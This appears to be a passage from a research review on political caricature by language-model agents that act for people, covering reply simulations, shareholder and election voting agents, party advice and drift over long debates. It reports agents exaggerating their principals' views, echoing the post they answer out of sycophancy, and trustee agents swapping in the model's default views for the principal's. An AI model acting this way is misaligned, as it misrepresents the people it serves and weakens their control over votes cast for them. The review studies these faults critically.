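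When DeepSeek's larger model had only the leaning score, about 45% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican. When it had the biography and posts, 95% were. For users whose posts were neutral on average, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration, meaning that a model systematically amplifies a person's most noticeable traits beyond what the person's own behaviour shows. The larger Gemini model, an exception, still wrote a good number of neutral replies when it had the posts, and its replies came closest to the real users' politics.

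In one exchange from the study, an agent picked the right side but still wrote a bad reply. Someone had warned that people who refused to vote for Biden were putting democracy at risk. The real user answered that the writer would lose their rights by voting for Biden. The smaller Google model began its reply with "Exactly!" and then attacked the radical left and called Biden a menace. The reply was recognisably on the user's side, but it made no sense as an answer to a post defending Biden.

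### The ideological consistency score

Nudo and colleagues measured how closely replies matched a person's politics with an ideological consistency score. They first rounded each person's leaning to C, which is +1 for averages above 0.25, −1 for averages below −0.25, and 0 for anything in between. Each reply also has a value s of +1, 0 or −1. The score is then:

loss for one reply = |C − s| / 2

consistency = 1 − average loss

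Suppose half of a right-leaning user's replies are pro-Republican, 40% are neutral and 10% are pro-Democratic. Of the replies his agent writes for him, 95% are pro-Republican and the rest are neutral.

| Type of reply | Loss | User's replies | Agent's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 40% | 5% |
| Pro-Democratic | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| **Consistency** | | **0.70** | **0.975** |

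The user's average loss is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, so he scores 0.70. The agent's average loss is 0.025, so it scores 0.975. A faithful agent would score about 0.70, because the user himself doesn't talk like a Republican all the time. For a partisan, a score above the person's own is the sign of exaggeration, though a developer might mistake it for an excellent result. When given the biography and posts, agents for both Republicans and Democrats generally scored above the people they imitated, especially agents using the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models.

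For neutral users the sign is reversed, so an agent that scores lower than the real person has made them sound more partisan. A neutral reply scores 1 and a partisan reply scores 0.5, whichever side it takes. An agent that is neutral 71% of the time therefore scores 0.855, and one that is neutral 13% of the time scores 0.565.

The score also doesn't measure intensity. "I'll probably vote for Trump" and a tirade against Democrats both count as +1, so an agent could match a person's score while making every opinion more extreme. The exaggeration coefficient measures this kind of error in survey answers.

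### Fewer neutral replies, more emojis

The percentages below compare DeepSeek's larger model with the real users as a whole, using the counts of replies by political leaning in the study's supplement.

| | Real users | DeepSeek, leaning score only | DeepSeek, biography and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral replies | 48% | 54% | 8% |
| Pro-Democratic replies | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Pro-Republican replies | 32% | 31% | 29% |
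| Pro-Democratic replies with a hashtag | 4% | 83% | 71% |
| Pro-Democratic replies with an emoji | 13% | 39% | 66% |

Nearly half of the real replies took no side, although they came from people who posted a lot about an election. With the richer prompt, DeepSeek wrote almost no neutral replies, and the increase in partisan replies was entirely Democratic. DeepSeek may have made Democratic users sound more partisan than they were, or it may have made neutral users sound like Democrats. The second would look more like drift towards the model's default view than caricature, but we can't tell the two apart from the totals.

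Part of the gap in neutral replies may come from the classifier, which labels a message neutral unless it explicitly supports a party or its candidate. People often write replies that mean little outside the thread. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who answered a post about NASA's hottest month on record with "LOL". Llama 3.1 8B, imitating that person, wrote "By a landslide in the land of make believe". Both replies mock the claim, but a classifier given only the reply could not tell that from "LOL". An agent that adds a campaign hashtag makes its side obvious, so it will seem more partisan than a person who holds the same view and says less.

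The difference in hashtags is hard to dismiss, however. Nudo and colleagues found that #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones, and the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often. A few hostile hashtags, including one that mocked Trump's age, were slightly less common in DeepSeek's replies.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that giving a model more of a person's history makes its writing more stylised. Their figures support this for emojis but mostly not for hashtags. When the agents had real posts to imitate, five of the six models used hashtags in a smaller share of their pro-Republican replies, though only the larger Gemini model came close to the real users' share. The agents' range of vocabulary also moved closer to that of real users.

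### Toxic replies

Nudo and colleagues used Perspective API, a tool that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, and counted any message that scored above 0.6 out of 1 as toxic. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. Agents given only a political leaning score wrote very few toxic replies. Agents given biographies and posts wrote more, and the two Google models exceeded the human rate.

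The researchers also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in the agent's prompt. If an agent had copied the person's usual tone, its replies would have spread evenly across the ranks. For nearly all the models, most replies ranked above the middle, and many of the smaller Google model's replies were at least as toxic as anything in the prompt. This comparison can exaggerate the problem for polite people. If none of someone's 30 posts scores above 0.10, a reply that scores 0.15 ranks at the top even though it isn't toxic by ordinary standards. People may also be ruder when they answer a political opponent than when they post on their own account, so the person's real reply to the same post is the fairer benchmark.

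Agents in other simulations have shown the opposite fault. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) reports that agents calibrated on real data wrote in a consistently too neutral style. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists difficulty in reproducing toxic behaviour among the known limits of such simulations. Differences in prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since Nudo and colleagues' agents were also mild until they had a person's posts to imitate. An agent given only a short label might make an angry partisan sound too polite, and adding his posts to the prompt might make him sound worse than he is.

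### Are right-leaning users distorted more?

Nudo and colleagues report that the models caricatured users on both sides but consistently distorted right-leaning users more. They cite, among other evidence, a slightly greater overuse of politically charged hashtags in Republican replies. Overall hashtag use doesn't show the same pattern. When given users' biographies and posts, DeepSeek put a hashtag in 60% of its pro-Republican replies and 71% of its pro-Democratic ones, compared with about 5% and 4% for real users. The asymmetry may be real for some traits, but it doesn't hold across all the results.

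*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that on a social network whose users are all language models, conservative posts were the most toxic, followed by liberal and then moderate ones. This ranking would suggest a caricature of conservatives only if it differed from the ranking among real users of a similar network.

### What might cause the exaggeration

Nudo and colleagues attribute the caricature to training. They suggest that because slogans and party labels are good predictors of the text around them, a model learns to give them extra weight and then overuses them. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A test would require comparing models that differ in little besides their training.

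The prompts could be a simpler explanation for much of the result. The richer prompt told the model that the biography reflected the person's ideology and values, and to use it to guide tone and priorities. The posts all came from a collection about the election, so someone who mostly posts about gardening would look like a person who only talks about Trump and Harris. Nudo and colleagues accept that a user's general history might have produced different results. The 100-character limit probably contributed too, because it leaves room for a slogan but not for many qualifications.

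Adding a hobby such as gardening to the prompt might not be enough, though. Michailidis and colleagues added non-political preferences to the personas in their simulated social network, and the network remained as polarised as before. Their models included GPT-5.4 mini, which is much newer than the models in Nudo and colleagues' study.

An agent's developer might still want to use a person's past writing, because it carries information that a description lacks. When Schwager and colleagues had three small models predict real users' replies, past replies were a better guide than a written biography. But past writing can also make an agent's replies harder to tell from human ones. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models reply as users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the models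 had only a description of the user, a classifier could tell their replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. Examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts lowered the classifier's accuracy.

But the replies that sounded most human were further in meaning from what the users had written. On Bluesky, the typical similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The change is small, and similarity was already low, partly because social media replies are hard to predict. Even so, a principal who thinks her agent's draft sounds like her has learned little about whether she would have made the same point.

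### Writing about the persona instead of the topic

Nudo and colleagues needed a real reply to compare with each agent's. Cheng and colleagues designed CoMPosT in 2023 to detect caricature without one, by comparing a model's texts with each other. For a conservative writing about emissions reports, the method needs three sets of texts:

- comments by a conservative on emissions reports;
- comments by "a person" on emissions reports;
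- comments by a conservative on no particular topic.

The first step measures individuation, or whether the persona makes any difference. A classifier labels each comment on emissions as the conservative's or the generic person's. If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference to the text, and there is no caricature to measure.

The second step measures exaggeration. Cheng and colleagues find the words that best separate the generic person's comments on the topic from the conservative's comments on nothing in particular. They use a language model's numerical representations of those words to draw a line between the topic and the persona. They then calculate how far along this line the conservative's comments on emissions fall:

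exaggeration = (target − generic person) / (persona without a topic − generic person)

Suppose that the generic person's comments are at −0.2 on the line, the conservative's comments without a topic are at 0.3, and the conservative's comments on emissions are at 0.1. The comments on emissions are 0.3 from the generic person's, and the comments without a topic are 0.5 from them, so the exaggeration score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that the conservative's comments on emissions were as focused on the topic as the generic person's, and a score of 1 that they were no more focused on it than comments written without a topic. An agent that writes mostly about free markets and climate activists, and hardly mentions the report, would score close to 1.

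Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 personas, in an imaginary online forum and in interviews. "Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both settings. General topics such as health or relationships produced more caricature than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics produced more than controversial ones. This second difference was largest for the two political personas, conservative and liberal. The model apparently brought politics into subjects where it had no obvious place. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the method is still in use. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it as one of ten benchmark tasks and closely reproduced its scores with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

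If the pattern holds in current models, the shareholder's agent should be less likely to caricature the shareholder when commenting on one company's emissions report than when answering an open question about business and the environment. But a high caricature score can't prove that the agent has misrepresented anyone, because every text in the comparison comes from a model. Some real conservatives do bring up free markets whenever emissions come up, and the text that scores highest for caricature could also be the most accurate for them.

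### Political comments after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about people who write with a model's help. The researchers studied 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The data cover the three months before and the three months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, plus the same months a year earlier to adjust for seasonal changes.

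Wang and colleagues measured political slant by comparing the phrases in each comment with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. Democrats said "gun violence" more often, for example, and Republicans said "gas prices". On a scale from −1 to 1, comments by liberal users moved 0.003 further left after the launch, and those by conservative users moved about 0.003 further right. Most comments score very close to zero, so they equate this shift to moving a typical partisan's comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly over the same period among both liberals and conservatives.

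Slant shifted mostly among people who commented less often. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, which suggests they were using ChatGPT more. Comments that looked machine-assisted moved away from the writer's usual position and towards the politics of the post they answered. So people sounded more partisan when replying to their own side and more moderate when replying to the other side. The first effect was larger. Wang and colleagues attribute it to sycophancy towards the post.

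The study's weakest point is how it identifies machine-assisted comments. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% probability of being human, even though three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT's launch. The researchers responded by treating the 30% of comments with the lowest human-probability scores as machine-assisted, a group that must include many comments people wrote alone. A reply that borrows the original post's phrases would also count as a move towards its politics, even if the writer disagreed with it. The data end three months after the launch, so they describe early users of a model that is long out of date.

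The fall in hostility fits Nudo and colleagues' finding that agents rarely wrote toxic replies until they had a person's own posts to copy, assuming few Reddit users gave ChatGPT their old comments. The change in slant may not be caricature, because the comments seem to have picked up the politics of whoever the writer was answering instead of exaggerating the writer's own. The two errors look the same in a thread full of conservatives, where either would make the shareholder sound further right than she is. In a thread full of liberals, caricature would still make her sound too conservative, while echoing the thread would make her sound too liberal.

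## Voting and bargaining on a person's behalf

Readers can discount an exaggerated comment, but a vote counts in full and a deal may be binding. A few experiments have had agents vote or bargain for real people, who could compare the results with what they wanted. None measured caricature, but they come closer to real delegation than any study of survey answers or social media posts. In other research, models predicted people's policy choices, voted for invented citizens or recommended a party.

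### Thirty students and their agents

The week before the Stanford class trained its agents, its thirty students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals. They didn't know their instructors would later use these votes as a test. The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on the same proposals. According to *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the agents matched their students 62% of the time on average, and two agents matched on all ten proposals.

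An average of 62% is better than chance, but if most students agreed on most proposals, an agent that always voted with the class majority could have done as well or better without knowing anything about its student. The instructors didn't report that comparison. They later picked out the three most divisive proposals for another exercise, so some of the other seven probably had a clear majority.

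Both students with perfect scores had steered their agents towards difficult questions. One opened with a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality. About twenty questions later, she noticed that the agent was still asking mostly about environmental, social and diversity issues, which her paragraph had already covered. She told it to ask ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard and controversial, and it turned to gun control and health care. The other student answered only a few questions before he asked the agent to interview him about his values and challenge his answers. The agent occasionally summarised its conclusions about him, and he could respond.

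Luck may explain some of this. The instructors put the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 for agents that voted at random, but these agents matched their students more often than chance. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching its student on each proposal, the odds of at least two perfect scores among thirty would be about 1 in 40.

Other students' methods also seem well suited to revealing exceptions, though the instructors don't give their scores. One student wrote five long answers that included limits on his own rules. His reasoning about emissions also applied to pollution and deforestation, but not to ESG (environmental, social and governance) proposals. Another asked his agent what it had assumed about him. It replied that he wanted transparency but no restrictions, which was correct, although he had never put it that way. A conservative with that view might vote for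 an emissions report and against an emissions limit, and an agent told only that she is conservative would probably miss the difference.

Data from Habermolt also suggest that asking people about the topic itself helps. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes averaged 0.75, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.65. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and distinctive opinions aren't necessarily accurate.

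### Intensity, trade-offs and red lines

The Stanford class then put its agents into a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements, vote on the three divisive proposals, and buy or sell votes. The software enforced every deal an agent accepted. Students could read their own agent's reasoning but couldn't intervene.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the two he cared about more. The student said this was what he would have wanted, though the instructors warn it may have been a fluke. Another student's agent switched sides on the proposal she cared about most and gave no clear reason. She suspected she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. Many agents wasted tokens by paying others that were already voting their way.

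The instructors concluded that an agent needs more than a list of its principal's positions. Suppose that the shareholder wants both an emissions report and a limit on executive pay. An agent that knows only that she supports both can't tell which vote to trade away. It also needs to know how strongly she holds each view (she cares more about pay), which trade-offs she would accept (she would give up the report to get the limit) and which votes she would never trade. Without this information, the agent may infer her priorities from her political label and fight hardest for whatever conservatives are known to care about, which would caricature her priorities even though it had all her positions right.

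The legislature was a classroom demonstration run only once, and the tokens were worth nothing outside it. Nobody recorded in either the legislature or the earlier test whether the agents' wrong votes made students look more or less partisan, so the class provides no evidence about caricature.

In a negotiation, some exaggeration might even help the principal. A person who wants 40% of a budget for one priority might tell her agent to demand 60%, hoping to end up near 40%. Anthis and colleagues tested this tactic in almost 6,000 simulated talks, where agents for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. The researchers told some agents to state their person's preferences in numbers, some to exaggerate those numbers relative to the group's draft, and some to give no numbers. They then measured how far the final budget overlapped with the one each person had wanted.

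Agents that stated accurate numbers had the most influence. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only Gemini models, the overlap was 73.5% without numbers, 75.9% with accurate numbers and 75.6% with exaggerated ones, so exaggeration gave no advantage over accuracy. Agents also gained influence when they were told to be less cooperative or to write longer messages. An agent can evidently argue harder for a person without misstating what the person wants, although someone who dislikes confrontation might not recognise herself in such an agent.

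When Anthis and colleagues ran similar talks for real people, some participants complained that their agents had been too mild, and one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". Conservative participants were more satisfied with their agents than other participants were. But they were also more satisfied than others when they spoke for themselves, so this doesn't show that the agents represented conservatives especially well.

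### The party line as a benchmark

Augmented democracy is the idea that citizens could vote on individual policies instead of choosing between parties, with software agents letting them take part in far more decisions than they have time for. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines whether models could predict such votes. The experiment first appeared in a 2024 paper, so its models are old.

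During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula, the left-wing candidate, and Bolsonaro, the right-wing candidate. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models, training them further to adjust some of their parameters, on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from each person's political orientation, age, sex, education and location. LLaMA-2 7B was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were right 69% or 70% of the time.

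Gudiño-Rosero compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. This is the right benchmark for detecting caricature because the rule treats everyone as a partisan who never departs from the party line. An agent that follows the rule can still be right on most votes, as in the example of the shareholder's ten proposals, so an agent has to beat the rule to show that it has captured more than a person's political label.

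The models beat the bundle rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models, two political orientations and two programmes. The three exceptions all involved left-wing volunteers and Bolsonaro's proposals, where a caricature of the left would be most likely to go wrong. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, for which the rule makes no prediction.

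However, a model can be more accurate than the rule and still treat everyone in a group alike. These models had no information about a volunteer's other choices, so they would make the same predictions for two people with the same description. They may have learned where left-wing Brazilians in general disagree with Lula, or only which proposals were popular with everyone. An agent with only that knowledge would avoid the crudest caricature of the person it acts for, but it would miss the ways she differs from others who fit her description. All six models were also less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals.

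### Adding up the votes of a whole fund

Shareholders face a bundle problem too. Some large fund managers let investors pick a ready-made voting policy, such as one focused on ESG or on religious values. In a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard, only 2% of eligible investors did so. The AI representatives that Fulay and colleagues propose in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* would instead judge every proposal separately. The fund would then weight each investor's vote by the money they had invested:

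fund's support = sum of (investor's share of the fund × probability that the investor approves)

Random errors about individuals matter less in a sum like this because they tend to cancel out. In the Brazilian data, the choices of only 5% of the volunteers were a poor guide to each policy's popularity with the whole group, with an R² of about 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised the R² to about 0.75. Errors from caricature are not random, because they push everyone with the same label in the same direction.

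Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the fund should use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a yes or a no. That choice could decide the emissions vote. In this invented example, 60% of conservative investors and 10% of liberal investors oppose the report, and the agents are given only the investors' political labels.

| | Share of the fund | Probability of approving | Vote after rounding |
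|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 55% | 0.4 | No |
| Liberals | 45% | 0.9 | Yes |
| Fund's support for the report | | 62.5% | 45% |

The probabilities are accurate, and without rounding the fund backs the report. With rounding, it votes against the report even though investors with most of the holdings want it. Each agent makes its best guess for its own investor, but together the agents represent a divided group of conservatives as unanimous. Keeping the probabilities would correct the fund's vote, but it wouldn't tell an investor whether her own vote was right. Fulay and colleagues suggest telling investors how their agents voted and why, so that investors can correct mistakes. They haven't yet tested any of this with real investors.

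### Agents that vote on their own judgement

A trustee agent might seem less likely to caricature its principal, because it asks what would be good for her instead of what people like her think. Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, and four models, all now old, voted for them on ten contested policies and five on which experts largely agree. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it rated how well a yes and a no would serve the person, from 0 to 100, in the short and the long term. In one version of the method, the researchers combined the ratings like this:

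value of a vote = α × short-term rating + (1 − α) × long-term rating

Suppose the agent rates a yes vote on the emissions report at 30 for the shareholder in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 60 and 50. If α, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, yes scores 38 and no scores 58, so the agent votes no. If α is 0.2, yes scores 62 and no scores 52, so it votes yes. The shareholder could choose α herself, but the model produces the ratings, so its own views could still have a large effect on the vote.

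The next table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's default view, which tended to be liberal. The trustee figures come from versions that gave most weight to the long term.

| Invented voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |

The trustee agents drifted towards the models' default votes rather than caricaturing the people they represented. The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24, mostly because the trustees voted on Republicans' behalf much as the models would have voted anyway. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees.

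The delegates, however, may have exaggerated the voters' politics. A gap of 73 points looks wide for a set of policies that includes compulsory sex education and a government pension for everyone over 65, which many real Republicans might support. Nobody can check whether the delegates exaggerated, because the voters were invented.

Fulay and colleagues see a benefit in trustees on the five policies with expert agreement, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions. Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But the experts' position was every model's default on all five, so better judgement and drift towards the default would have produced the same result. On these figures, a trustee agent would almost certainly support action on emissions whatever the shareholder thought. That might leave her better off, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

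### Advice on which party to vote for

A model that recommends a party has to turn a person's opinions into a choice on the ballot, as a voting agent does, though the voter can ignore its advice. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models during Japan's general election in February 2026 by describing 36,300 invented voters to them. The voters had opinions on twelve issues, including defence spending, nuclear power and whether married couples may keep separate surnames, according to a summary from APARC, a Stanford research centre.

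Changing a voter's position on one issue shifted the models' recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing their sex or region shifted them by at most 7 points. The models were right to give more weight to opinions than to demographics. But they overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, to left-leaning voters. Hall, in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, notes that three other parties held broadly similar positions on these issues, so he would have expected recommendations to be spread among them.

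That doesn't quite show an error. If the Communists were even slightly closer to a left-leaning voter than the other three parties, a model that always picked the closest party would name them every time. Even so, the advice treats many different people on the left as communists, and a voter who preferred a more moderate party with similar policies would probably see it as a caricature.

Hall thinks the cause is the text available to the models. The Communist Party's newspaper is free online, while major Japanese newspapers have blocked AI companies from collecting their articles. When Hall and Miyazaki asked models to classify websites, the models often labelled the party's site as independent journalism. If Hall is right, the models' information about the parties is skewed, and describing the voter in more detail wouldn't correct it.

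A German study used real voters. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The model saw each person's position on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate change, and how important each issue was to them. Atkinson and Saproza compared its advice with a simple rule that picks the party with the smallest value of:

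total disagreement = sum over issues of (importance × distance between voter and party)

The parties' positions came from a survey of experts. Gemini recommended the same party as the rule for about 68% of voters, and most of its other recommendations were for a different party on the same side of politics. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters. The rule matched 19% with the AfD, and just under 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the rule had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP.

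For these voters, Gemini's advice looks a lot like caricature. It picks their side of politics but goes too far. A voting agent could make this mistake if it followed what political scientists call a directional rule, which favours parties that take the voter's side strongly. Suppose a voter is at 8 on an 11-point immigration scale whose midpoint is 6, one party is at 7 and another is at 11. A directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's, which gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the party at 7 and 2 × 5 = 10 for the party at 11. It therefore picks the party at 11, even though the party at 7 is closer to the voter.

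Atkinson and Saproza mention directional reasoning as one possibility, but it doesn't fit Gemini's recommendations on the left. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to only 2% of voters, compared with 5% under the rule, and sent most of the others to the centre-left SPD. That made left-wing voters look more moderate than they were. Other possible explanations are that the AfD appears more often in the training data, or that Gemini rates the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts do. Together with the Japanese results, this suggests that errors depend on how a model represents particular parties rather than on a general tendency to push voters towards the extremes.

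Despite these errors, following Gemini's advice would have led just over half of the German voters to a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12% to one further away. Voters choose parties for many other reasons, so the advice might not have been better overall.

### Who has judged the agents?

No study seems to have given an agent a partisan's goals, let it vote or bargain, and then asked that person or others who share their politics to judge what it did. The Stanford students could judge their own agents, but nobody examined the results by party. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment rated how well their agents had represented them, but the topic was AI policy, and no one else from their side of politics judged the agents. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) had agents trained on Flemish party manifestos negotiate a coalition,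 but they checked the deal against the manifestos and the real coalition agreement instead of asking party members.

Asking principals would help, but they may not notice when an agent serves them badly. *Training AI to Govern for Us* cites research in which weaker models got worse deals for the people they represented, who often didn't realise it. People can also prefer an AI that gets them worse results. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with more than 200 participants. They preferred an AI adviser that left them in control of a negotiation, even though they got better outcomes when an agent negotiated for them.

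*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested more directly whether people can tell which agent represents them better. Participants described their preferences to one agent and made choices for another to learn from. For about three-quarters of people, the agent that learned from their choices was at least as accurate as the other. But among those whose two agents differed in accuracy, only 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate one, which is statistically no different from guessing. The decisions weren't political, and people might find it easier to recognise an agent that gets their politics wrong.

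## How represented views shift over long conversations and tasks

Suppose the shareholder's agent starts by accurately placing her at 5.0 on the 7-point scale for environmental regulation, then spends an afternoon discussing the emissions report with other investors' agents. By the end, its messages may reflect a different position, even though nobody has edited her file.

A language model writes each message in response to everything in its context, including the principal's file, the other side's arguments and its own earlier messages. The file stays the same length while the rest grows. After the agents exchange 40 messages of 150 words each, a 300-word file makes up less than 5% of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer and often fall back on their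 default behaviour. One study it cites found a significant change within eight rounds. Models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, and Törnberg and Schimmel similarly found that they adapt to a user's stated politics. An early concession can add to the problem, because later messages have to be consistent with it.

An agent that changes position isn't always making an error, since its principal might have changed her mind too. When people joined Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions themselves instead of sending an agent, their preferred allocations shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points. An agent is unfaithful if it shifts when its principal would not, or in a different direction than she would. Almost no studies can test for this, because most use simulated people or models with no principal.

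### Drift towards the model's default

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration, and its models are long out of date. The researchers had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and then play them in debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the model's default view. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. The ratings weren't added to the conversation, so they couldn't influence it. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different partisans and averaged the results.

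With GPT-3.5, the default agent's ratings stayed about the same, and the partisans' ratings moved towards the default's. On three of the topics the default leaned towards the Democrats' view, so the Republicans moved the most. On illegal immigration it favoured neither side, and both parties moved towards the middle. Most of the change came in the first round. The partisans' ratings moved the same way when the researchers removed the default agent, so its arguments can't have been the cause.

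Republicans who talked only with other Republicans also became more moderate, and so did Democrats who talked only with other Democrats. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, where like-minded groups of Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

To check whether the default was responsible, the researchers changed it. They put 100 general questions about politics to a partisan agent, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. They then reran the debates with the same life stories. When the model had been trained on Republican answers, all three agents rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that a model's own politics influence an agent regardless of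 its persona prompt. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the training may have changed the agents' opening positions as well as their final ones.

The drift may have made some agents more like real partisans. The researchers had instructed the model to give every Republican and Democrat their party's polarised position on all four topics, so the agents may have started as caricatures. No real partisans took part in the same debates, so we can't tell whether the agents moved towards real partisans' views or past them.

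Newer models don't all behave this way. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between pairs of models on 20 controversial topics. One model was assigned to support a proposition and the other to oppose it, and both rated their own position from 1 to 5 after each turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from either side, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposition ended up more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive position throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so that position may have been close to its default.

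The side an agent argues against may matter too. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with four open-weight models for five turns. Over those turns, the rate at which the models accepted arguments rose from 40% to 68% for progressive positions and from 7% to 27% for conservative ones. Part of this gap reflects the models' initial agreement with progressive positions. But even when left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position, the models accepted the left-wing users' reasoning about 14 percentage points more often, after statistical adjustment.

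Elbouanani and colleagues also ran a newer version of the training check, in which they trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. The copy trained on Wikipedia favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points, while the copy trained on Grokipedia favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the left-wing advantage fell from 8.6 points to almost nothing.

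These models had no persona, so we can only infer that an agent speaking for a conservative would be similarly receptive to the left. If so, an agent built on one of them would probably concede more when representing the conservative shareholder than when representing a liberal investor. Another developer's model might do the opposite.

Agents can also agree too readily when the topic isn't partisan. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. In every discussion, the agents reached agreement by the earliest round at which it could end. The researchers then switched to the budget task, where more money for one priority means less for another. When real people took part, those with less cooperative agents preferred being represented over speaking for themselves more strongly than the average participant did.

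### Hardening under challenge

In other experiments, political personas became more extreme when replying to a counter-argument. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models write as political personas, replying first to an online post and then to someone who had argued against it. Another model scored how strongly each reply expressed the persona's ideology, on a scale from 0.9 to 4.6. The models' average scores were between 3.4 and 3.75 for replies to the post and between 3.9 and 4.05 for replies to the counter-argument. Among far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that the judging model classed as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%.

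The score measures forceful wording as well as ideology, so part of the increase may be a change in tone. Olejnik used no human raters, and one of the four models was also the judge. The counter-argument was aimed at the post's author, whom the persona may not have agreed with. No real partisans answered the same comments, so the more extreme replies could be accurate, since people get heated when someone contradicts them.

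An agent's beliefs can also grow stronger when the other speaker supports them. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built 3,309 personas from respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey and ran each through 30-turn conversations. In some conversations, the other speaker tried to intensify a belief the persona already considered important. The persona then rated the belief as more important, offered more time and money for it, and became more accepting of violence. It also became more hostile to the belief's opponents relative to its supporters. Related beliefs grew stronger too, while the persona's answers about an unimportant belief stayed comparatively stable.

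Most of the increase came early. When the other speaker discussed the same belief neutrally, the persona's answers changed little. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, played both speakers, and many of the beliefs were not political, such as the belief that spending time outdoors is good for people. So the study is better evidence that a conversation partner can push a persona to extremes than that current agents take their principals' politics to extremes.

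### Why some agents moderate and others harden

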